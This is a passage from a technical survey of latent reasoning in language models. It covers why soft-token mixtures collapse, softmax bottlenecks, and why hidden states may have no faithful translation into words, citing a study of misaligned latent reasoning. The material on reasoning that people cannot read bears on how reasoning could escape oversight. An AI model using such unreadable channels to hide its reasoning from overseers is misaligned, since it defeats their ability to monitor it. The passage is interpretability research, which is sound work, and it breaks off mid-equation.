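Without such training, models process soft tokens almost like ordinary ones. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues applied Soft Thinking to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 64 layers, on MATH-500. When they replaced a soft token with its most probable token, the old and new hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical direction. In the middle layers, the logit lens gave nearly identical predictions for both.

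Most of these soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. The entropy of their weights averaged 0.18 nats, about the same as a mixture with 96% of one token and 4% of another. An even mixture of two tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. One would therefore expect the hidden states to be similar even if the model preserved mixtures perfectly.

To create real mixtures, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal weights to the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens. By the middle layers, the predictions again closely resembled those for the top token alone, but the other tokens still had some effect. With equal mixtures of three, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 97.1% to 94.0%, and average reasoning length rose from about 4,300 to 5,400 tokens. Ordinary soft tokens did not improve accuracy over written reasoning either (96.5–96.8%), but they made the reasoning slightly shorter.

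A final experiment tested Pythia-1B on equal mixtures of randomly chosen tokens. In the fully trained model, the entropy of the predictions dropped sharply in the last layers, however many tokens were in the mixture. In a copy with random weights, the entropy stayed near its maximum. Copies saved at many points in training showed that the drop developed gradually, which links it to learning to predict text.

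Low entropy in the last layers does not prove that the mixture has disappeared, because those layers predict the next token and need not describe the current one. A model given an equal mix of "left" and "right", for example, might be confident that the next word is "turn" and still retain both directions. The comparison with random weights has a similar weakness, because an untrained model has no basis for confident predictions.

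## Why a blend of words collapses into one word

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that models without special training process soft tokens almost like ordinary ones, yet Soft Thinking seemed to make such models more accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three open models with 32 or 70 billion parameters. QwQ-32B's average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 83.8% to 86.3%, and the other two models gained 1.7 and 1.1 points. On programming benchmarks, each model's average rose by less than one point.

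These gains depend heavily on the rule that ends the reasoning after a long run of confident predictions. The table shows QwQ-32B's accuracy on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

| Method | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 76.9% | 62.0% |
| Soft Thinking without the stopping rule | 73.3% | 57.0% |
| Soft Thinking with the stopping rule | 83.3% | 62.7% |

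Without the rule, the mixtures did worse than written reasoning, because the model tended to repeat itself until it ran out of space. Zhang and colleagues tried several settings of the rule and reported the best. A fair test would apply the same rule, with the same tuning, to written reasoning. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

### The second branch ends early

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, ran Soft Thinking on eight benchmarks with the same sampling settings throughout. Soft Thinking did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models, by an average of 6.4, 2.3 and 3.8 points.

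To find out why, they examined about a million reasoning steps in QwQ-32B. They compared the model's next-token predictions after a soft token with its predictions after just the most probable token and after just the second most probable one. The soft token's predictions were nearly identical to the top token's and often completely different from the second token's, partly because most soft tokens are close to a single token.

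In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used real mixtures. They selected steps where the two leading tokens led to different continuations and set the tokens' weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the result with runs on each token alone. Over the first two or three layers, signs of both tokens grew stronger. After that, the overlap with the 0.6 token rose to 100%, while the overlap with the 0.4 token fell.

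The model builds the next soft token from predictions that follow the leading token, and then follows the leading token of that one too. The result resembles greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and tends to produce generic, repetitive text. This explains much of the loss in accuracy, but the mixtures seem to have done some harm of their own. In QwQ-32B, greedy decoding scored slightly higher than sampling on average (82.6% against 82.4%), while Soft Thinking scored 80.1%.

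The second token may not disappear completely. Attention at later positions can read the states of the first few layers, where both tokens were still visible, and a logit lens at one position cannot show whether this happens.

### How much of a mixture survives the layers

*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) gives the most detailed account of why mixtures collapse. In one experiment, Backour took three words for things with obvious colours, such as blood, grass and sky, and combined half of the first word's embedding with a quarter of each of the others. The resulting vector was put into a question about its colour. A model that read the weights as probabilities would give red a probability of 50%. Averaged over six triples and ten wordings, the model gave the first word's colour a probability of 99.5%. In a test of 325 three-way mixtures, two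 models answered almost entirely with a single colour for nearly every mixture, with abrupt boundaries between the colours.

To follow the loss through the layers, Backour used mixtures of two words in 1,000 questions, such as whether something is fast or slow, with a blend of "rocket" and "turtle" in the place of the object. If $h(w)$ is the hidden state for a mixture with weight $w$ on the first word, the recovered mixture weight is

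$$\alpha(w) = \frac{\big(h(w) - h(0)\big) \cdot \big(h(1) - h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1) - h(0) \rVert^2}.$$

This measures how far the state is along the line from the second word's state to the first word's. Suppose that "turtle" gives the state (0, 0), "rocket" gives (4, 0), and a mixture with 70% "rocket" gives (3.8, 1). Then $\alpha$ is 3.8 × 4 / 16 = 0.95, so the mixture's state is most of the way to that of "rocket".

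The preservation score, which Backour calls CALIB, summarises the errors over many weights:

$$\mathrm{CALIB} = 1 - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[\,|\alpha(w) - w|\,\big].$$

The constant $Z$ is chosen so that perfect preservation scores 1 and a hard switch at $w = 0.5$ scores 0. For evenly spread weights, $Z$ is 0.25.

Any network with nonlinear layers will distort a mixture to some extent. To measure how much distortion training adds, Backour compared each model with five copies of the same architecture with random weights. The table gives the scores at the final layer.

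| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

Training makes the distortion much worse, and larger models preserve mixtures less well. In Qwen3.5-27B, the recovered weight is off by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with 10 in the untrained copies. After one layer, the trained Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.820, better than the 0.696 of its untrained copies, but its score then fell steadily with depth. The smallest Gemma model lost most of the mixture in the first quarter of its layers and recovered some of it later.

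The scores may overstate how much information is lost, because $\alpha$ ignores movement away from the line, such as the 1 in (3.8, 1). A model could use that movement to record that its input was a mixture. The questions also favor a sharp decision, because a model that has learned to sort things into fast and slow needs a boundary between them, while a random network has no such categories. Blends of two plans or two lines of argument might lose more or less information than blends of a rocket and a turtle.

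### Averaging scores is not averaging probabilities

Repairing the layers would not be enough. Suppose that they carried a mixture through perfectly, so that the final scores for each token were an exact average of the scores after word A and after word B:

$$z(w) = w\,z_A + (1-w)\,z_B.$$

The softmax exponentiates these scores, which turns sums into products. The probability of each token $y$ is therefore a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the total is 1:

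$$q_w(y) \propto e^{\,w z_A(y) + (1-w) z_B(y)} \propto q_A(y)^{w}\, q_B(y)^{1-w}.$$

For example, suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 after A, and 0.2 and 0.8 after B. An even mixture should give 0.55 and 0.45. The geometric means are $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.2} = 0.424$ and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.8} = 0.283$, which rescale to 0.60 and 0.40.

The error can be much larger when the two branches disagree strongly. In the maze where left leads to a bridge and right to a tunnel, suppose that the model's predictions are as follows:

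| Next word | After "left" | After "right" | True average | Geometric mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 19% |
| tunnel | 0.1% | 90% | 45% | 19% |
| path | 9.9% | 9.9% | 10% | 62% |

A geometric mean is high only for a word that is plausible in both branches. The vague word "path" therefore scores higher than "bridge" or "tunnel", which show where each branch leads. A search needs to keep both of those options, so Soft Thinking could not carry one out even if the layers were perfectly linear.

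### How small differences grow or fade

The distorted probabilities become the weights of the next soft token, so the errors can build up. Backour analyses this with two tokens, A and B. Let $w$ be the weight on A and $u = 2w - 1$, so $u$ is 1 for pure A, −1 for pure B and 0 for an even mixture.

Let $\Delta_A$ be the log-odds of A over B as the next token after pure A, and $\Delta_B$ the same log-odds after pure B. If the layers are perfectly linear, the log-odds after a mixture are

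$$w\,\Delta_A + (1-w)\,\Delta_B = b + L u, \qquad L = \frac{\Delta_A - \Delta_B}{2}, \quad b = \frac{\Delta_A + \Delta_B}{2}.$$

The coupling $L$ measures how differently the two branches rank the next tokens, and the field $b$ measures any preference that they share. Converting the log-odds back into a probability and then into the next value of $u$ gives

$$u' = \tanh\!\left(\frac{b + L u}{2}\right).$$

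The same equation describes how a simple model of a magnet settles into a magnetised state.

When $b = 0$ and $u$ is small, $\tanh x \approx x$, so each step multiplies $u$ by about $L/2$. An even mixture is therefore unstable if $L > 2$ and stable if $L < 2$. When the two branches mirror each other and $L = 2$, each gives its own continuation a probability of 88%. The next table starts from a mixture of 55% and 45% ($u = 0.1$). Its last column shows what would happen at $L = 4$ if the model averaged the two branches' probabilities exactly.

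| Step | $L = 1$ | $L = 4$ | Exact average, $L = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.20 | 0.096 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.38 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.64 | 0.090 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.85 | 0.086 |

At $L = 4$, $u$ settles near 0.96, which is a 98/2 mixture. A slight initial preference has become near certainty without any new evidence. At $L = 1$, $u$ shrinks towards 0, so 70/30 and 30/70 mixtures both end up close to 50/50. No single token dominates, but the information about which option was more likely is lost.

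In practice, $L$ changes from step to step, and Backour proves a version of each result for changing $L$. If $b$ is 0 and $L$ always stays above some value greater than 2, the word that starts with more weight keeps the larger share, and the mixture becomes at least as lopsided as it would at that value. If $L$ stays between 0 and some value below 2, the influence of the starting weights shrinks at least geometrically. This also holds when $b$ is not 0, but the mixture may then settle away from 50/50. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, $L$ is 1.79 and $b$ is 0.41. If those values stayed fixed, every starting mixture would end at about 83/17.

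Amplification above the threshold is the more serious of the two failures, because an exact average never increases $u$ when $b = 0$. The fading of the starting weights is easier to justify, since they should matter less over time if either branch can easily lead to either continuation. At $L = 1$, for example, each branch gives its own continuation a probability of 73%, and the starting weights would fade slightly faster under an exact average than under the softmax.

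To find out which case applies to real models, Backour ran Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B on the two pure branches for 50 steps and mixed only their final scores. The coupling was mostly above 2 and the field was much smaller. Mixtures that started just above and just below 50/50 quickly moved to opposite ends. Since no layer processed a mixture, the softmax and the feedback must have caused the collapse.

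Backour also divided the measured couplings by a range of temperatures, and the behaviour changed near an effective coupling of 2, as predicted. This test is weaker than it seems, because Backour applied the equation to recorded couplings instead of running the models again, so the result mainly confirms the mathematics.

### What a correction would have to know

A fixed adjustment, such as always flattening the weights, cannot undo a distortion that changes with the context. Suppose there are only two candidates, A and B, and some contexts add 1 to the log-odds of A while others subtract 1. The correction must subtract 1 in the first kind of context and add 1 in the second, so it needs an input that distinguishes them, for which a single number is enough.

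Backour generalises this to $K$ candidates, whose weights are described by $K-1$ log-ratios, $a$. Let $x$ be the model's representation of the context and $\Phi(x, a)$ the log-ratios after one step. Before each step, a corrector $f$ adjusts the weights using $m$ numbers, $r(x)$, that it extracts from the context. To keep one particular mixture $\bar a$ unchanged in all contexts near $x_0$, it must satisfy

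$$\Phi\big(x, f(\bar a, r(x))\big) = \bar a.$$

The right side does not change with $x$, so the derivative of the left side must be 0. Any direct effect of the context on the mixture must therefore be cancelled by an effect that passes through $r(x)$. Since $r(x)$ has only $m$ numbers, it can cancel changes in at most $m$ independent directions. If small changes in context can push the mixture in all $K-1$ directions, then

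$$m \ge K - 1.$$

The theorem assumes that all three functions are smooth and that preservation is exact. Backour did not measure whether contexts push mixtures in every direction. Even if they do, ten candidates need only nine numbers, and a hidden state has thousands. The bound rules out simple fixes, but not a trained network that learns to make the correction.

Keeping the blend's weights unchanged is also the right goal only at some steps. When a model learns that the bridge is closed, for example, the weight on "left" should fall. A useful corrector would have to cancel the distortion but still let evidence change the weights.

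### Adding noise

Wu and colleagues' own remedy is to make soft tokens random. They add a random number $g_i$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the logarithm of each token's probability $\pi_i$, then apply a softmax with temperature $\tau$:

$$y_i = \frac{e^{(g_i + \log \pi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k + \log \pi_k)/\tau}}.$$

The token with the largest weight is then a random sample from the original probabilities, and the other tokens keep some weight. Wu and colleagues also tried noise from a Dirichlet distribution. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks.

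| Method | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B | Skywork-OR1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 78.5% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
| Soft Thinking | 72.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| With Dirichlet noise | 78.4% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| With Gumbel noise | 79.6% | 83.0% | 83.4% |

Adding Gumbel noise to Soft Thinking raised scores by 3.0 to 7.4 points over plain Soft Thinking, but by only 0.4 to 1.1 points over ordinary sampling. (The individual scores for QwQ and Skywork average 83.6% and 84.6%, slightly higher than the published figures, which would raise the largest gain over sampling to 1.6 points.) Randomness alone, without any mixture of words, therefore gives most of the improvement over plain Soft Thinking.

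Even the small remainder may not come from parallel reasoning. At the temperature of 0.5 that Wu and colleagues used, one of two equally likely tokens gets at least 90% of their combined weight in half of all draws. Usually, then, most of the weight goes to one branch at random and a little stays on the other, and a coupling above 2 would amplify that imbalance.

### Keeping a trace of the other tokens

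Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, sample a token as usual and then blend it with the distribution it came from. Their method, Mixture of Inputs, gives token $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{H p_i + (\beta + 1 - H)\, y_i}{\beta + 1}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$, $y_i$ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, and $\beta$ is a setting. $H$ is the entropy of the distribution divided by its maximum, so it is 1 only if every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.

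Zhuang and colleagues' method beat ordinary sampling by an average of 1.8 points across four models and four benchmarks. Part of this gain may come from tuning. On two of the benchmarks, they chose the best of 72 settings for their method, which has the extra parameter $\beta$, and the best of 12 for ordinary sampling. On the other two, they fixed the settings in advance, and the gain averaged 1.3 points. Feeding back the plain probability-weighted mixture lowered the average score of three of the four models by 6 to 12 points.

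The formula gives very little weight to alternative tokens. If two tokens each have a probability of 50% and the vocabulary has 150,000 tokens, $H$ is only 0.058. With $\beta = 1$, the token that was not sampled gets a weight of 1.5%. At the lowest $\beta$ that Zhuang and colleagues tried, it gets 2.3%. The blend may indicate to the model that its last choice was uncertain, which could be useful, but it is unlikely to carry a second line of reasoning. Backour suggests that the method works by keeping the coupling low, but with such small weights it behaves much more like ordinary sampling. *CoTS* (2026) also blends a sampled token with a soft mixture, to limit the drift that repeated soft inputs can cause.

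### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Soft Thinking fits this process poorly because, as *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) notes, it is deterministic, so a given context always leads to the same soft token. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding random noise to the averaged embedding, at about a third of the typical size of an embedding.

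They also trained a control with "fuzzy" tokens, which have the same noise added to a mixture that is practically a single token. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K. All versions generated ordinary tokens during the test.

| Training | GSM8K: one attempt | GSM8K: best of 32 | MATH-500: one attempt | MATH-500: best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 96.8% | 38.0% | 82.0% |
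| Ordinary tokens | 75.9% | 94.1% | 34.6% | 72.4% |
| Fuzzy tokens | 76.7% | 97.4% | 42.6% | 83.2% |
| Soft tokens | 77.2% | 97.9% | 43.5% | 84.8% |

A "best of 32" score counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 attempts was correct. Ordinary training made the attempts less varied, while training with noise left them as varied as the original model's or slightly more so. Fuzzy tokens brought nearly all of the benefit, which suggests that the noise was its main cause. In another training run, on the DeepScaleR dataset, fuzzy tokens had a best-of-32 score of 83.3% on MATH-500, compared with 80.6% for soft tokens.

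The models also generally did best with ordinary tokens at test time, regardless of how they were trained, so soft tokens can improve training even if the trained model never reasons with a mixture. Separate attempts differ from one another, but each may follow a single path. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with Gumbel noise, reports that reasoning can still degrade or become repetitive when a model encounters unfamiliar soft tokens.

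### Pushing away from the favourite

Fu and Luo (2026), in *SeLaR*, use soft tokens only at uncertain steps, about a tenth of the total, and sample ordinary tokens elsewhere. At an uncertain step, they average the embeddings of the three most probable tokens to get $e$, then move it away from the embedding $e^*$ of the most probable one:

$$\tilde e = e + \bar H\,(e - e^*).$$

$\bar H$ is the entropy of the three probabilities, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In effect, the formula multiplies the weight of every token except the most probable one by $1 + \bar H$. If "left" has 55% and "right" 45%, with a negligible third token, the new weights are 27% and 73%, which puts "right" ahead instead of restoring the balance.

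Fu and Luo checked whether their method merely swaps one dominant token for another. They took 200 steps at which the top token was less than twice as likely as the second, and applied the logit lens one step later. Without the push, deep layers shared about 73% of their leading tokens with a run given only the top token and 40% with a run given only the second. With the push, the figures were about 55% and 60%. Both tokens seem to remain influential, but these averages would look similar if the first token dominated at some steps and the second at others. Results for individual steps are needed to show that both survive together.

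Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 79.7% with ordinary sampling to 83.6%. Nearly all of the gain came from two sets of 30 AIME problems, where the model solved two more problems in one set and four more in the other. Fu and Luo also chose the best entropy threshold for each benchmark separately. With one threshold for all five, the best average was 80.9%. Without the push, the average was 75.7%, so using unmodified soft tokens at uncertain steps was worse than ordinary sampling. The push evidently matters, but the small gain could come from trying less obvious tokens or from keeping two alternatives.

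### Bypassing the vocabulary

The softmax may be part of the problem, and a model could avoid it by feeding back its last hidden state, as Coconut does, but this requires training. When Zhang and colleagues tried it with QwQ-32B without training it to do so, the model solved none of the AIME or LiveCodeBench problems and its outputs always reached the maximum length. Zhuang and colleagues also found that their models could not interpret hidden states as inputs. *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts* (2026) proposes a compromise, a trained projector that mixes 12,000 to 24,000 learned vectors instead of about 150,000 token embeddings.

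Training can teach a model to accept hidden states, but the layers can still merge or discard alternatives. Backour regards Coconut's uneven results as a sign that removing the softmax is not enough. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and CODI did not benefit from seeing several valid written solutions to the same problem. A method that learned to hold several solutions in one thought might be expected to benefit, but the lack of benefit does not prove that a method holds only one.

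Backour's experiments cover two model families and mostly use mixtures of two words. They do not measure performance in a model trained for latent reasoning, and such training may change both the layers and the coupling. Backour proposes training directly on mixtures, as CoT2 and Latent-SFT do. Latent-SFT performs well with averaged embeddings, which suggests that passing thoughts through the vocabulary need not prevent useful reasoning once a model has learned to use the result.

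## Why a hidden state may have no translation into tokens

Even if a model reasons well with latent thoughts, people may be unable to read them. *Ulterior Motives* (2026), a study of misaligned reasoning in such models, states that latent thoughts "have no inherent textual interpretation". That is true in the sense that Coconut's training never pairs a thought with a text. A text might still convey what a thought contains, but a faithful translation would have to include everything in the vector that affects later steps. Several features of language models make this difficult.

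### One token leaves out the alternatives

In the maze where "left" has a probability of 48% and "right" 45%, translating the state as "left" omits an option that is almost as likely. *Reflections on Neuralese*, an essay on reading latent reasoning, argues that some such loss is unavoidable. Latent thoughts are useful only if they carry information that converting them into token probabilities and sampling would lose, so decoding them the same way must lose that information.

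This argument is stronger against sampled tokens than against the full list of next-token probabilities. That list completely describes a soft token, for example, and can hold a lot of information. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that, in almost all transformers, different prompts lead to different next-token probabilities. It also cites experiments in which trained decoders often recovered a prompt from the probabilities alone. In practice, though, nobody can read 150,000 numbers per thought, and a list of the ten most likely tokens leaves out the rest.

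### Different vectors can have nearly the same scores

Scores can hide differences between hidden states partly because the rescaling step before the unembedding removes a vector's length. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for "left" and one for "right". The states (4, 1) and (8, 2) point in the same direction, so a logit lens gives them identical scores. The next layer also rescales its input, so it adds the same vector to both, say (0, 3). The first state becomes (4, 4), a tie, while the second becomes (8, 5), which still favours "left". Coconut rescales each thought before feeding it back, so in that method length can carry hidden information only between layers.

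Vectors of equal length can also differ in directions that the unembedding barely reads. Suppose that a third coordinate records whether the map of the maze is reliable (3) or out of date (−3), and that the output vectors are (1, 0, 0.01) for "left" and (0, 1, −0.01) for "right". Leaving out the rescaling, which affects both states equally, the scores are as follows:

| Hidden state | Score of "left" | Score of "right" | Probability of "left" |
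|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 2.03 | 0.97 | 74% |
| (2, 1, −3) | 1.97 | 1.03 | 72% |

The two lists look almost the same, but a neuron in a later step that computes the ReLU of the third coordinate outputs 3 for one state and 0 for the other.

Real models have directions in the residual stream that only weakly affect the unembedding's output. Singular value decomposition ranks directions by the strength of this effect. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) called the weakest ones "dark" and tested whether they were just noise by filtering them out. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) examined what the weakest 5% do in Qwen3-8B. When given passages containing a false fact, the model preferred the passage's answer to the true one in 88% of cases. Shuffling the dark components among the positions of the text at four successive layers reduced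 this to 22%.

As a control, they shuffled enough of the more visible directions to do the same damage to general text prediction. The model still preferred the passage's answer in 81% of cases. Shuffling the dark components lowered scores on factual questions without a passage by at most two points, so these components seem to help the model use its context in particular. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B, where the preference for the passage fell from 83% to 65%.

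*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) reports a similar division in 18 models. On prompts with one-word answers, the part of the residual stream most closely tied to the next token had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, but disturbing the rest also disrupted the models' output. This is weaker evidence of hidden content because the rest can include directions for words other than the predicted one, and the unembedding may read those well.

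Weakly read information still affects the scores slightly. The complete list of scores, at full precision, would determine the rescaled state almost exactly, but recovering the state this way would yield coordinates rather than words. If a direction changes every token's score slightly, no token names what that direction represents. Researchers could use a probe to read the direction without the vocabulary if they knew what to look for.

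### Some mixtures are beyond the output layer

The output layer also limits which probabilities a hidden state can produce. For example, if the hidden state is a single number $h$ and three tokens have the output values 1, 2 and 3, their scores are $h$, $2h$ and $3h$. Token 3 is the most probable when $h$ is positive, and token 1 is the most probable when $h$ is negative, but no value of $h$ makes both of them more probable than token 2.

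Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, describe the general limit. Imagine a table $A$ with a row for every context, a column for every token, and the true log-probabilities as its entries. A model with $d$ dimensions produces the table of scores $HW^\top$, where each row of $H$ is a hidden state. Every row of scores is a weighted sum of the same $d$ basic rows, so the table's rank is at most $d$. The softmax ignores any constant added to a whole row, which can change the rank by at most one. Therefore, if

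$$d < \mathrm{rank}(A) - 1,$$

the model must give wrong probabilities in at least one context, however good its layers are. Yang and colleagues argue that natural language has a high rank because predictions depend on fine details of context, but they present this as a hypothesis.

The limit can affect even the few most likely words. Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, consider a sentence that could equally well end in "king" or "woman". Output vectors often form parallelograms, with king + woman = queen + man. Taking the inner product of both sides with any hidden state $h$ gives

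$$h \cdot \text{king} + h \cdot \text{woman} = h \cdot \text{queen} + h \cdot \text{man}.$$

If the output vectors for "king", "woman", "queen" and "man" form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man, the two pairs always have the same total score. Suppose "king" scores 6 and "woman" 4. Then "queen" and "man" also total 10, so at least one of them scores 5 or more and beats "woman". "King" and "woman" therefore can't be the top two of the four words, however large the model is. In practice, the parallelogram is only approximate. If the two sums differ by a vector of length 0.01 and the hidden state has length 20, one pair's total can exceed the other's by at most 0.2, so "king" and "woman" could both lead by only a tiny margin.

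To test this, Chang and McCallum trained GPT-2, with its output vectors fixed, on sentences that offered two such words. After a sentence about preferring either Paris or Germany, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%. A version that averaged the probabilities from several softmaxes gave "Paris" 54% and "Germany" 39%.

The pattern of errors also fits the geometry. For capitals and countries at opposite corners of a parallelogram, using several softmaxes lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 3.30 to 2.18. For neighbouring corners, which the equation does not rule out, perplexity fell only from 2.42 to 2.26. The averaging has to come after the softmax because, as Yang and colleagues point out, averaging the hidden vectors first produces another hidden vector with the same limit.

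These results concern the output layer, not how much the vector can represent. A latent thought could represent "king or woman" in a form that later layers use correctly, even if a logit lens ranked "queen" above one of those two words. The decoded list would then include a word that was not part of the thought.

In theory, the limit need not be severe. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, show that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that $2k$ dimensions are necessary and sufficient for even mixtures of any $k$ tokens. One suitable arrangement numbers the tokens and gives token $i$ the output vector $(i, i^2, \dots, i^{2k})$. For a chosen set $S$ of $k$ tokens, some hidden state then produces the scores

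$$-c \prod_{s \in S} (i - s)^2,$$

apart from a constant that the softmax ignores. Every token in $S$ scores 0 and all the others score less, by a margin that grows with $c$. With 5,120 dimensions, this works for any 2,560 tokens.

However, it depends on a convenient arrangement of the output vectors and on setting the hidden state very precisely. Training arranges words according to how people use them, which is how the parallelograms arise. Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. Godey and Artzi trained small transformers on a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. Two dimensions would have been enough, but models with 576 still failed to learn the pattern properly when the vocabulary was very large.

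### A list of words can lose their connections

A hidden state that represents Anna in Paris and Ben in Rome might decode into the four names at 25% each. A state with the cities swapped might decode the same way, even if the model distinguishes the two through some form of binding, so the decoded tokens would not show who is in which city.

*MUX* (2026) shows that a weighted sum of tokens can preserve their order if the weights depend on position. For example, if each weight is half the previous one, four tokens get weights of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. "Paris" then gets 4/15 in "Anna Paris Ben Rome" but 1/15 in "Anna Rome Ben Paris". Repeated words can also be placed, because each combination of positions has a different total. A word in the first and third positions, for instance, gets 10/15. Anyone who knows the weights can therefore recover the whole sequence.

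The method trains latent thoughts to represent such sums, and it outperformed strong latent reasoning methods in tests with four language models. These results show that a translatable thought can also be useful, but the method cannot help anyone read a model that did not learn this code. The weights must also record order, so a weight of 27% no longer means a word is 27% likely.

### Earlier layers use different coordinates

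The logit lens decodes an earlier layer as if the layers after it added nothing. This works only if the earlier layer already represents words the way the last layer does. Suppose an early layer stores the evidence for "right" in its first coordinate and the evidence for "left" in its second, and later layers swap the two coordinates. The state (3, 1) in the early layer favours "right", but the logit lens decodes it as "left".

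*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) found that this kind of mismatch is common. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens often showed the word the model had just read instead of a plausible next word. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average word probabilities differed from those of the final layer by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

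Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a translation for each layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell).$$

In the example, $A_\ell$ would swap the two coordinates, turning (3, 1) into (1, 3). The vector $b_\ell$ accounts for what later layers add on average. Training adjusts both so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model stays unchanged.

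The tuned lens was much less biased and predicted text better. It also seems to rely on information that the model uses. When Belrose and colleagues removed individual directions from the hidden states of Pythia-410M, those with a larger effect on the lens's output generally had a larger effect on the model's output too (the rank correlation was 0.89).

A tuned lens translates a hidden state into the model's eventual prediction for the next token. If the state also contains a plan for a later sentence, the lens is not trained to show that plan unless it affects the next token. The model outputs no token after most latent thoughts, and *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) notes that training does not supervise them directly. Their token scores therefore may not mean anything, so a lens trained to reproduce those scores could be accurate but uninformative.

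### Some states name nothing

A vector may also stand for a concept that has no word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts, and propose inventing words for the ones they don't share. In their demonstrations, one new word let them control the length of a model's answers and another made its answers more varied, but both words express ideas that people already had. A word for a concept found only in a machine would be harder to establish, because people would have to learn its meaning from examples of how the model uses it.

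Other vectors work more like settings than concepts. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies neurons that write almost entirely into directions the unembedding discards. These neurons make the hidden state longer without favouring any token. The final rescaling then shrinks the rest of the state, which reduces the differences between token scores. For example, if "left" leads "right" by 2 points, it has 88% of their combined probability. If the neurons double the state's length, the lead halves to 1 point and the share falls to 73%.

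Switching such neurons off changes how confident the model is but rarely which word it ranks first. They make the model less certain whichever word it favors, so no list of tokens could represent their effect. The dark components that Kuleshova and colleagues studied may include a similar control. Strengthening these components in Qwen3-8B made the model rely more on the passage it was given.

### What a sentence could convey

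The main reply to all these difficulties is that a translation can be longer than one word. "Probably left, but possibly right" expresses a mixture, "Anna is in Paris and Ben is in Rome" keeps the facts together, and "be less certain" describes what the confidence neurons do.

*Reflections on Neuralese* argues that token embeddings are so sparse in the space of possible vectors that a useful concept may be very hard to translate into tokens. But a translation can use several tokens, and a vocabulary of 150,000 allows more than $10^{51}$ sequences of ten. Translation then depends on whether one of these sequences expresses the concept and whether anyone can find it.

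One possible test is to search for a text that the model processes the same way as the vector. The essay points out that such a text usually takes up several positions and the vector only one, so their activations do not correspond one to one. It adds that searches for an input that produces a particular activation often end in gibberish, which may produce the activation but explains nothing to a person.

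### Hidden states determine the text that produced them

A stronger-sounding reply comes from Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. They prove that, in almost all transformers of the usual kind, no two prompts produce the same last hidden state. If $r(s; \theta)$ is the state for prompt $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$, the squared distance between the states for two different prompts is

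$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s; \theta) - r(s'; \theta) \rVert^2.$$

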